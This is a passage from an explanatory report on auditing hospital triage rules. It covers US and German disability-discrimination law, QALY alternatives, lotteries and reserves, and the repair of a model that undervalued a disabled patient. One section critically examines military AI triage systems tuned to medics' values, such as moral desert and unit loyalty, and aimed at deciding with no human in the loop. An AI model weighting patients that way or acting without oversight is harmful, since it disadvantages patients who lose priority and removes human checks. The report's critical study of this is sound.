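In 2010, Congress wrote a narrower restriction into the Affordable Care Act as Section 1182(e), which the Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America quotes in a comment letter (AAFA, 2023). It bars the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds comparisons of treatments, from using a dollars-per-QALY threshold to establish which care is cost-effective or recommended. It also bars the health secretary from using QALYs as a threshold for coverage, payment or incentives in Medicare. The bans also cover similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability. They don't apply to hospitals that rank patients for ventilators, or to private groups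 such as ICER that publish estimates of cost per QALY.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 let Medicare negotiate the prices of some drugs. When Medicare considers research comparing treatments, it must not treat extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending the life of someone who is younger, not disabled or not terminally ill. This rule applies whatever the measure is called and adds age and terminal illness, but it covers only those negotiations.

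The restriction most relevant to hospitals is section 84.56, which HHS (2024) added in May 2024 when it overhauled Section 504 regulations that had rarely changed since 1977. A hospital may not deny or limit treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, a judgment that the patient will burden others, or a belief that a disabled person's life has less value. If a disabled patient needs treatment for a separate condition, the hospital must offer whatever clinically appropriate treatment it would offer a similar patient without the disability. Doctors can still refuse treatment for a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason, so a poor chance of benefit remains relevant.

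Section 84.57, *Value assessment methods* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations bars hospitals and other recipients of federal health money from using any method that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny disabled people an equal opportunity for care. The ban also applies when they act through a contractor, so buying a ranking from a vendor is no defense. It is not limited to QALYs, which addresses a concern raised by the Alliance for Aging Research (2023), an advocacy group, that an explicit ban on QALYs would leave room for similar methods.

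However, the section covers only life extension. AAFA had pointed out that the Affordable Care Act's restriction was not limited in that way. The formula for QALYs shows what the limit means in practice. With the same symbols as before ($T$ for years of life and $q$ for quality, 1 with treatment and 0 without), the gain can also be written as

$$q_1\,(T_1 - T_0) + T_0\,(q_1 - q_0)$$

The first term is the value of the added years. A hospital that ranks patients by this formula has a problem under section 84.57 if disability lowers $q_1$, as it did for Deepak, whose liver transplant gained 11 QALYs while Valentina's gained 20. Counting every added year as 1 QALY gives them 20 each. The second term, the improvement during years the patient would have lived anyway, can stay as it is, so Yin's surgery for paraplegia still gains 18. This adjusted measure avoids a direct conflict with the section,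 but it doesn't count the benefit of curing a disability during the added years. For Beth, it would rank 60 years with blindness above 35 years with sight, though she prefers the 35 years with sight.

Even a hospital that counts each year of life equally will rank someone lower if a disability shortens their life. The text of section 84.57 does not settle whether this discounts life extension "on the basis of disability". When OCR resolved its complaints, states such as Tennessee and Arizona avoided the issue by considering only short-term survival.

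#### What is in force, and what could change

The 2024 regulation took effect on July 8 of that year. In December 2025, HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2025) proposed to revise one paragraph, section 84.4(g), which lists conditions that do not count as disabilities. The revision would exclude gender dysphoria (distress about a mismatch between someone's gender and the sex recorded at birth) unless it results from a physical impairment. That would remove protection from patients who have no other disability. However, a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the statutes cover the condition, and its ruling is binding in five states, including Maryland and Virginia. The proposal would not change sections 84.56 or 84.57.

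A less visible change, in an April 2025 HHS notice about gender dysphoria, may matter more for triage. The notice stated a general principle that the long explanations published with federal regulations are not enforceable where the regulation's own text is clear. Lawyers often rely on these explanations to interpret a short provision. Given the notice, an auditor should tie a finding to the words of section 84.56 or 84.57 and treat the explanation as weaker support. Seventeen states are also challenging the regulation in court.

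Supporters of a wider ban want Congress to extend the limits on QALYs beyond Medicare. In February 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to do this for Medicaid and other federally funded health programs, but it did not become law. Any such bill still pending when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Even a complete ban on QALYs would not affect the other two reasons for F's low weight.

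### Rules on software

A separate federal regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, covers the tools that hospitals use to make decisions about patients. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. The regulation applies to any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, including printed points tables and language models.

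Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. This is close to a legal duty to audit, but it covers only tools with such inputs. The cost-prediction software that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race as an input, so a hospital could have done the required search and missed it, even though the general ban on discrimination would still apply. The search could also miss a penalty for bed-days. To find such problems, a hospital has to compare outcomes between groups, whatever the inputs are.

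The regulation doesn't set a maximum error rate or require a particular test, so OCR has considerable discretion over what counts as a reasonable effort. OCR's priorities also depend on the president. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and regulations to the extent they impose liability for disparate impact. The order did not repeal any statute, does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, and does not apply to cases of direct exclusion.

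The order matters most for findings about race. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race in federally funded programs, forbids only intentional discrimination. Agencies issued regulations that also cover unequal effects, but since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) private individuals have not been able to sue to enforce them. If an auditor showed that SOFA overestimates deaths among Black patients, and nobody intended this, those patients would depend largely on a federal agency to act under Title VI, and the order tells agencies to do so less often. Disabled patients have more options, since a hospital that refuses to correct a score for a disability may be liable for failing to make a reasonable modification.

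The European Union's AI Act regulates the software itself, and lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among the high-risk uses of AI. Developers of high-risk systems must assess risks, examine training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, keep logs and design for human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027. They would give auditors much better records, but they do not specify how much weight a disabled patient should get, so a developer could thoroughly document a bad objective.

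### Germany's missing triage law

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has come closer than any American court to specifying what a triage objective may count. In 2020, nine people with disabilities and chronic illnesses complained that the state had done nothing to protect them if intensive care ran short. The court's *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021) upheld the complaint for eight of them. The constitution forbids disability discrimination, and the judges held that when lives are at stake, lawmakers must also protect people from such discrimination by others, including doctors.

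The complainants needed only evidence of a real risk, not proof that anyone had already lost a bed. Much of that evidence came from the guidelines that German doctors were using. The guidelines ranked patients by their chance of surviving the current illness, which the Court accepted. But they also treated frailty and other illnesses as signs of a poor prognosis. The Court worried that doctors would confuse disability with frailty or other illnesses, since a frailty scale can give someone a worse score just because they need help with daily life.

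The Court rejected long-term survival as a criterion. Ranking by life expectancy would regularly put people with life-shortening disabilities last, and stereotypes could make doctors underestimate how long they would live. In QALY terms, the Court accepted counting lives but ruled out life-years and quality scores. It left lawmakers to choose how to provide protection, such as through legal criteria, decisions by several doctors, written records or better training.

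Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term probability of survival, and not disability, age or frailty as such. In general, two doctors with at least two years of intensive care experience had to examine each patient independently and agree. Hospitals could not take treatment away from one patient to give it to another. This ban would have prevented the losses at reassessment that dominated the New York replay, but it would also have made new patients wait longer for a bed, whatever their chances of survival.

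Fourteen doctors challenged the statute with the support of the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union, according to the Deutscher Behindertenrat, Germany's disability council. In an order published in November 2025, the Constitutional Court struck down section 5c, with two of the eight judges dissenting. The statute restricted doctors' freedom to practice their profession, and the federal parliament had no power to impose that restriction because triage is for the states to regulate. The Court did not decide whether the criteria themselves were acceptable. Its ruling was retroactive, so legally the statute never existed, but the 2021 duty to protect disabled people still stands.

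In June 2026 the states' health ministers agreed, with no votes against, that Germany needs a triage law. The Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), the minutes of their meeting, records that they commissioned a legal opinion to determine whether the states can pass one themselves or a federal law is necessary, and to propose wording. Until a law passes, an auditor in Germany can compare a hospital's objective with the 2021 order but not with statutory triage criteria, because none exist.

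### What a lawful objective can still do

Suppose the hospital fixes everything about F's ranking that the law clearly covers, by counting F's added years in full and correcting the prediction. F's weight rises from 0.48 to 0.67. If a court then allowed the penalty for bed-days, a patient like E with a 41% chance of survival would still get the bed ahead of F, whose chance is 60%. The hospital might defend this by pointing to a long queue of people whom E's shorter stay would help. If there is no queue, the rule would still be lawful, but it would lose lives without that benefit.

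Germany's approved criterion, which ranks patients by their chance of surviving with treatment, has a different weakness. In the two-bed ward, it saved fewer people than possible because it gave a bed to A, who had a good chance of surviving without one. It would also leave both of the ward's disabled patients without a bed. The criterion would not reduce the number of people saved if everyone would die without treatment, as the judges may reasonably have assumed for intensive care, but the problem would return if a hospital used it for less sick patients.

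Discrimination law also protects only certain characteristics. Stanford's vaccine formula penalized residents for having no fixed department, which is not a protected characteristic, but Stanford still replaced the formula. An auditor should therefore report a low weight even when the hospital's lawyers have approved the rule. The auditor should also ask the hospital to give its reason for the weight in writing, because legal approval lets the hospital keep the rule but doesn't explain why F should wait.

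## Choosing and monitoring a replacement objective

Any objective a hospital adopts as a replacement will also set weights. Even a plain lottery does this, because it gives a patient whose chance of survival would rise by 10 percentage points the same chance of a bed as one whose chance would rise by 90. Each point therefore counts nine times as much for the patient with less to gain. The hospital should give its reasons for the new weights and measure what would be lost by using them before it adopts them.

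### Alternatives to the QALY

American officials have considered three alternatives to the QALY for Medicare's drug price negotiations. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* (Lakdawalla and Doctor, 2024) compares them using a hypothetical treatment that raises the chance of surviving an illness from 10% to 100%. The illness lowers everyone's quality-of-life score by a fifth, from 1.0 to 0.8 for people without a prior disability and from 0.5 to 0.4 for people with one.

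| Measure | Gain without prior disability | Gain with prior disability |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Equal value of life-years gained | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Health years in total | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GRACE | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Equal value of life-years gained is the adjusted formula that avoids a direct conflict with section 84.57. It counts each added year as 1, and improvements in quality only for the years the patient would have lived anyway. Health years in total also counts each added year as 1, but it counts improvements over all the years the patient lives with treatment. With $T$ for years of life and $q$ for quality, as before, the two gains are

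$$(T_1 - T_0) + T_0\,(q_1 - q_0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (T_1 - T_0) + T_1\,(q_1 - q_0)$$

If a treatment doesn't extend life, both measures revert to QALYs.

GRACE, short for generalized risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness, keeps the quality scores but compares them with the patient's health before the illness, $q_b$:

$$\frac{T_1\,W(q_1) - T_0\,W(q_0)}{W(q_b)}$$

Here $W$ is a utility function that rises less steeply as health improves. Lakdawalla and Doctor use $q^{0.72}$. The illness leaves both groups with 0.8 of their earlier quality score, and $0.8^{0.72}$ is about 0.85, so both gain 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.77. *Measuring the Budget Impact of Nondiscriminatory Cost-Effectiveness* expresses this idea as a higher price limit for disabled patients. A buyer who normally pays up to $150,000 per unit of health would multiply that limit by a factor that rises with prior disability. In this example,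 the disabled group's factor is about 1.64, so the limit is about $247,000.

The example hides the differences between the alternatives because the treatment doesn't improve anyone's quality of life. Suppose instead that a patient with a permanent disability has a quality of life scored at 0.5 and will live two years without treatment. One treatment would extend that to ten years, and another would also raise the score to 0.8.

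| Measure | Longer life only | Longer life and better quality | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Equal value of life-years gained | 8.0 | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Health years in total | 8.0 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| GRACE | 8.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |

All three alternatives value this patient's eight extra years as highly as those of a patient in full health. But equal value of life-years gained leaves out most of the benefit of relieving the disability, and Lakdawalla and Doctor cite a proof that a rule based on this measure can select one policy when everybody affected prefers another. Health years in total includes the benefit of relieving the disability, but its results are hard to interpret, such as a gain of 11 for someone who lives only ten years.

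Both measures can also give contradictory rankings when the standard treatment changes. In one of the paper's examples, equal value of life-years gained shows a gain of 2.61 from replacing treatment X with Y and 2.84 from replacing X with Z, so Z ranks higher. But once Y is the standard treatment, the measure shows a loss of 0.09 from replacing it with Z. Patients live longer with Y than with X, so the measure now gives more weight to the lower quality of life with Z. This is a serious problem for an agency that sets drug prices over many years, but it matters much less to a hospital that ranks today's patients against the same alternative.

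Lakdawalla is one of GRACE's developers, but the paper acknowledges that GRACE treats disabled people equally only under two conditions. The utility function must have a particular shape, and a disability must lower quality by the same proportion before and after the illness. If the disability instead subtracts 0.2 before and after, the illness lowers the disabled group's quality from 0.8 to 0.6, and the group's gain is 0.73 instead of 0.77.

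GRACE also shifts money between patients. PIPC's *Understanding Alternative Methods and Metrics for Value Assessment*, written by a patient advocacy group, says those who lose out include people who need symptom relief for common conditions. With the utility function above, raising a quality score from 0.9 to 1.0 counts about three quarters as much as raising it from 0.3 to 0.4.

When treatment keeps patients alive without changing their quality of life, all three measures reduce to counting life-years. In the two-bed ward, counting life-years saved fewer than half as many people as counting lives, so none of these measures would settle who should get a ventilator first.

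### Repairs to the allocation rule

Considering only short-term survival, as Tennessee and Arizona chose to do, gives up years of life. In the two-bed ward, saving the most lives yields 3.8 fewer life-years than maximizing life-years. The hospital still has to correct errors in the survival score, such as the one caused by the coma scale.

#### Lotteries

Survival scores are seldom precise enough to rank two patients with nearly equal chances, so a hospital can group such patients and draw lots within each group. In the Rochester replay, with one ventilator for every two patients, *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* found overall survival of 36.3% under a lottery among all patients and just under 38% when the hospital ranked them by exact SOFA score. An earlier version of the study reported 37.6% under New York's three tiers. Compared with exact ranking, drawing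 lots within tiers therefore led to roughly three or four more deaths per thousand patients, and a lottery among everyone led to about 17 more.

Ranking by age did best, at 39.2%, so a hospital that refuses to rank by age and uses exact SOFA scores instead would save about 12 fewer lives per thousand. These losses are probably close to the maximum, because *Correction* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024), a note on the same study, reports that the rules differed most at about this level of ventilator scarcity.

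A lottery can also be weighted. *Fair Allocation at COVID-19 Mass Vaccination Sites* proposed giving people tickets in proportion to the COVID-19 death rate in their ZIP code, which in Chicago ranged from 27 to 324 per 100,000 residents. People in an area with 10.7 times the risk would get 11 tickets each. But 11 tickets don't always give someone 11 times the chance of getting a vaccine. Suppose two areas have equal populations, and residents get 11 tickets each in the first and one each in the second. With enough vaccine for a tenth of the people, their chances are about 18% and 2%. With enough for half, their chances are 84% and 16%, or about five to one.

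The extra tickets may not favor the high-risk area. If the vaccine prevents the same share of deaths everywhere, a dose there saves 10.7 times as many lives as a dose elsewhere, and a rule based only on lives saved would send every dose there first. The lottery saves fewer lives so that everyone has a chance at a dose.

A fair lottery doesn't help eligible people who never enter it. The Pennsylvania program described in *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* searched health records for eligible patients instead of waiting for them to ask. It prohibited excluding people for severe illness or disability, offered transport to people without a car, and arranged home injections of one drug for people too frail or disabled to travel.

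#### Reserved shares

A reserve sets aside part of the supply for a group and can rank people differently for that part. *Leaving No Ethical Value Behind* (Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, 2020) proposes reserves as a compromise in disputes such as whether medical workers should have priority. A points system allows only an all-or-nothing answer because it uses a single ranking for every ventilator. The published version, *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, 2024), attributes much of the criticism of priority systems during the pandemic to a restrictive feature of those systems.

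The order in which a hospital fills its reserved and open places matters a great deal. Suppose 20 patients each need a ventilator, and the hospital has ten, four of them reserved for disabled patients. The top-ranked patient has a 90% chance of survival with a ventilator, the chance falls by 2 percentage points with each rank, and nobody survives without one. The eight disabled patients are ranked 2, 5, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20.

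| Rule | Disabled patients treated | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 3 | 8.10 |
| Fill the reserved ventilators first | 4 | 8.06 |
| Fill the open ventilators first | 6 | 7.76 |

If the hospital fills the reserved ventilators first, three of the four go to disabled patients who would have got one anyway. If it fills the open ones first, two disabled patients get those, and the reserve helps four more. If a hospital announces a 40% reserve without stating the order, the size of the benefit is undefined.

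A reserve guarantees a share of the ventilators but doesn't correct the score. If the hospital ranks disabled patients by uncorrected SOFA scores, those with speech or movement impairments will still tend to come last within the reserve.

#### Corrections for neighborhood disadvantage

The University of Pittsburgh's 2021 policy subtracted a point for people from disadvantaged neighborhoods. Economists can instead calculate a weight from inequality in lifetime health. One common formula divides the expected lifetime health of the best-off group by that of the worst-off group, then raises the ratio to a power, $\varepsilon$, that represents aversion to inequality.

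Skarda, Lomas and Cookson (2026), in *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy*, show how much the result depends on the measure of health. In England, people born in the least deprived fifth of neighborhoods can expect 77.63 QALYs, and those in the most deprived fifth can expect 66.37. With $\varepsilon$ at 10, close to an estimate of the English public's view, a health gain in the most deprived fifth gets a weight of

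$$\left(\frac{77.63}{66.37}\right)^{10} \approx 4.79$$

If the analyst counts years in self-reported good health instead, the weight is 21.69. The weight is much higher because this measure gives a year in less than good health a value of 0, the same as death. Disability-free life expectancy likewise gives a value of 0 to years lived with a disability. An agency could therefore adopt a correction meant to help disadvantaged people without noticing that the correction treats disabled people's years as worthless.

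Even the lower weight is a strong commitment, since anyone who adopts it accepts losing up to 4.79 years of health in the least deprived fifth to gain one year in the most deprived. NICE announced in 2025 that it would start measuring how treatments affect health inequality but would not apply such weights.

### When scarcity changes the priority of the worst-off

The case for helping the worst-off first may depend on how much of the resource is available. In the model by Echenique and colleagues, which favors total benefit in a crisis and the worst-off at other times, frail patients go first if their share of all patients is below a threshold, and stronger patients go first if it is above. The threshold rises with the supply of ventilators. In the paper's example, a ventilator raises a frail patient's chance of survival from 10% to 20% and a strong patient's from 50% to 100%. With ventilators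 for half of all patients, frail patients go first only if they make up less than about 19% of patients. With ventilators for 90%, they go first even if they make up 60%.

A hospital that switches rules when a crisis begins can contradict itself. Suppose it has one ventilator, which would raise a frail patient's chance of survival from 20% to 40% or a strong patient's from 40% to 80%. It maximizes average survival in a crisis and the lowest chance of survival otherwise, and it defines a crisis as a result below 45% on whichever measure it is using. If it declares a crisis, it treats the strong patient and average survival is 50%, which is not a crisis by its own definition. If it declares normal conditions, it treats the frail patient and the lowest chance is 40%, which is a crisis. Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring the weights to match the level of welfare that the allocation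 produces. A hospital could more simply define a crisis by supply and demand before it allocates anything.

The model measures concern for the worst-off by the single lowest chance of survival, a weakness auditors should know about. If a hospital has ventilators for 99 of its 100 frail patients, treating all 99 doesn't raise that minimum, so the model adds no extra value for helping them. This is partly why the model switches toward stronger patients.

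The paper also describes the opposite policy, which gives the worst-off more priority as conditions deteriorate. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia directed scholarships to its poorest students, and American pandemic aid in 2021 barred states from cutting spending faster in high-poverty schools than elsewhere. Either policy can be made mathematically consistent, so the choice between them has to be made on other grounds.

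### Repairing the model that undervalued patient F

The hypothetical software that ranked patients by QALYs per bed-day gave patient F, who is disabled, 0.48 times the weight it gave patient E. A hospital could repair it in three steps, and a simple calculation shows what would be lost with each one. Suppose 80 patients like E and 20 like F are waiting. In both groups, the true chances of survival with a bed are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, nobody survives without one, and survivors live ten more years. Patients like E need 10 days each and patients like F need 15. The hospital has 550 bed-days, half the total needed, and never leaves a bed empty.

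| Version | F's weight | Disabled patients treated | Disabled survivors | All survivors | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 0.48 | 20% | 3.5 | 37.6 | 369 |
| Remove the quality score | 0.60 | 29% | 5.0 | 37.9 | 369 |
| Also remove the bed-day charge | 0.90 | 46% | 7.1 | 37.7 | 363 |
| Also recalibrate the predictions | 1.00 | 50% | 7.5 | 37.5 | 360 |

Removing the quality score makes outcomes almost no worse, even when measured in QALYs. The software also underestimated F's survival, which had pushed F's weight below the level that produces the most QALYs. Removing the bed-day charge results in 0.2 fewer survivors and 6 fewer QALYs, but only because there is a queue.

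After the charge was removed, the low prediction still lowered the priority of patients with long stays, which accidentally reproduced part of the charge's effect. Correcting the prediction in the last step removed that effect too, so fewer people survived. If the hospital kept the charge and corrected only the prediction, F's weight would be 0.67 and the total would be 37.9 survivors, the highest possible. The hospital should recalibrate in either case, and if it wants to charge for bed-days, it should do so openly rather than through a prediction error.

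The full repair more than doubles the number of disabled survivors, but reduces total survivors by 0.1 and QALYs by about 2%. These results are favorable partly because patients like F need only five extra days. If they needed 40, equal weight would lead to many more deaths, and a hospital might reasonably keep part of the charge. It can decide this properly only after doing the calculation with its own patients.

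### Tuning a triage system to its users

Another approach is to make the weights adjustable. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds a program called In the Moment, which tunes AI systems to how a particular person makes difficult decisions, beginning with battlefield triage. DARPA chose the companies Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the systems and CACI to evaluate them, with specialists in ethics and law as advisers (DARPA, 2023).

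The developers describe decision-makers by attributes. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) drew its attributes, which include fairness, utilitarianism and moral desert, from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. *ALIGN* (2025) includes a scenario in which a thief has more serious injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. The untuned system treats the thief first, but a system tuned to high moral desert treats the other patient first because of that person's greater "moral merit".

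Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a system in which a language model scores each option on the chosen attributes and a separate regression turns the scores into a recommendation. This is easier to audit than a single model that gives an answer directly, because an auditor can change one attribute's setting and count the people whose priority changes.

The latest paper, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, tested four attributes: merit (whether a patient was to blame for the situation), affiliation (whether a patient belongs to the medic's own unit), the medic's personal safety, and whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current ones. Tuned systems matched their targets better than untuned ones on all four. In a study, 64 military medical staff preferred to delegate to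 a system tuned to them over an untuned one in 85% of forced choices.

They also trusted a system more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.2, so similarity explained around 5% of the variation in trust. The 85% figure shows which of two systems people preferred, not how often they would hand over a real decision. Neither result measures whether patients did better. A medic who puts members of their own unit first will probably trust a system that does the same, and the study did not include the patients who would lose priority.

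British researchers ran similar trials in October 2025. The attributes included a patient's potential quality of life and life expectancy, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* by Dstl, the UK's defense laboratory. Several American states removed these considerations from their triage plans after disability complaints. Participants learned only after the exercise that they had been judging an AI. The program's second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity and aims to delegate decisions with no human in the loop, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*.

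#### Who should set the attributes

A reasonable argument for letting each medic choose is that the medic may bear the responsibility and may refuse to use a system whose priorities are very different from their own. But patients can't choose who is on duty. With personal settings, two patients with identical injuries could get different priority because they arrived on different shifts.

It seems better to separate attributes that mainly concern how a medic works from those that directly change whose welfare counts. Personal safety and the choice between searching and staying belong to the first group, though they can affect patients too. Merit and affiliation belong to the second. A health service could let clinicians adjust their way of working within limits and require public approval for any attribute that changes a patient's weight. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) points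 out that developers of adjustable models have to decide which attributes are acceptable at all, and that any such list will be partly subjective, which is a reason to involve more people in writing it. For the In the Moment research, the attributes came from the literature and from experts, and the users were medics.

### Publishing, checking and appealing the weights

A hospital should publish its weights in terms that patients can understand, along with how many fewer patients it expects to save by using them, so that people who disagree know what they are disagreeing with. For the repaired software, the hospital might state that it counts everyone's survival equally and ignores quality of life, life expectancy and length of stay. It would add that it expects to save 37.5 of every 100 patients this way, instead of the 37.9 it could save by penalizing bed-days, and that it accepts the difference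 so that disabled patients have the same access as others with the same prognosis.

#### Involving the people affected

The people whose welfare is being weighted should help choose the weights. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) quotes a call from early in the pandemic for "fair and consistent allocation procedures that include the affected parties", among them patients and clinicians. For a triage rule, those parties should include disabled people who might need a ventilator, and they should see the cost calculations before the hospital decides.

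Simulated participants are a poor substitute for real ones. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) used an OpenAI model to play two six-member panels that debated how to allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients. Both panels included a simulated disability rights advocate, and both chose to rank patients by prognosis and break ties with a lottery weighted toward deprived areas and health service staff. Replacing two of the six members changed the final positions of the other four, though some of that change could be chance because each panel held only one debate. Such debates may help a committee find arguments it has missed, but a character written by a researcher can't consent to a rule on behalf of disabled people.

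#### When to repeat the audit

The hospital should decide in advance what will trigger another audit.

| Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new model version, prompt or reasoning setting | Paired cases and implied weights |
| A new cutoff, points table or tie-breaking rule | The formula and the replay on past patients |
| A shortage more or less severe than those already tested | The replay, at the new level of supply |
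| A new disease or a different mix of patients | Calibration for each group |
| Lower access for a group than the hospital predicted | Who dropped out before scoring, then the scores |

The last trigger needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the hospital predicted that half of its disabled patients would get a bed. If that prediction is right, between 14 and 26 of the first 40 will usually get one, so the hospital should investigate if only 12 do. If it checks every week, chance will eventually cause a false alarm, so it should require a larger shortfall before investigating. Small hospitals may need to pool their records to have enough patients.

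Monitoring should also compare hospitals. Miller and colleagues argue that hospitals in a region should ideally share scarce equipment freely, but they doubt this would happen, given how close Los Angeles County came to rationing care. If disabled patients mostly go to the hospital with the worst shortage, they would get less treatment even when every hospital applies equal weights.

#### Appeals

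An appeal about a ventilator must be decided within hours. A patient, relative or advocate should be able to ask someone outside the triage team to check the facts behind a score, such as whether the patient spoke before the illness or whether a field is blank because a test was never done. Objections to the rule itself take longer and should go to the body that approved the weights, which should be able to suspend part of the rule while it decides.

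Appeals can also give some patients' welfare more weight, because patients with articulate relatives are more likely to appeal, and a successful appeal moves someone else down the list. The hospital should offer an advocate to anyone who has none, and automatically review cases where a disability may have distorted the score. It should also record who appeals and who wins. If one kind of error keeps appearing, the hospital should correct it for every patient, including those who never appealed.
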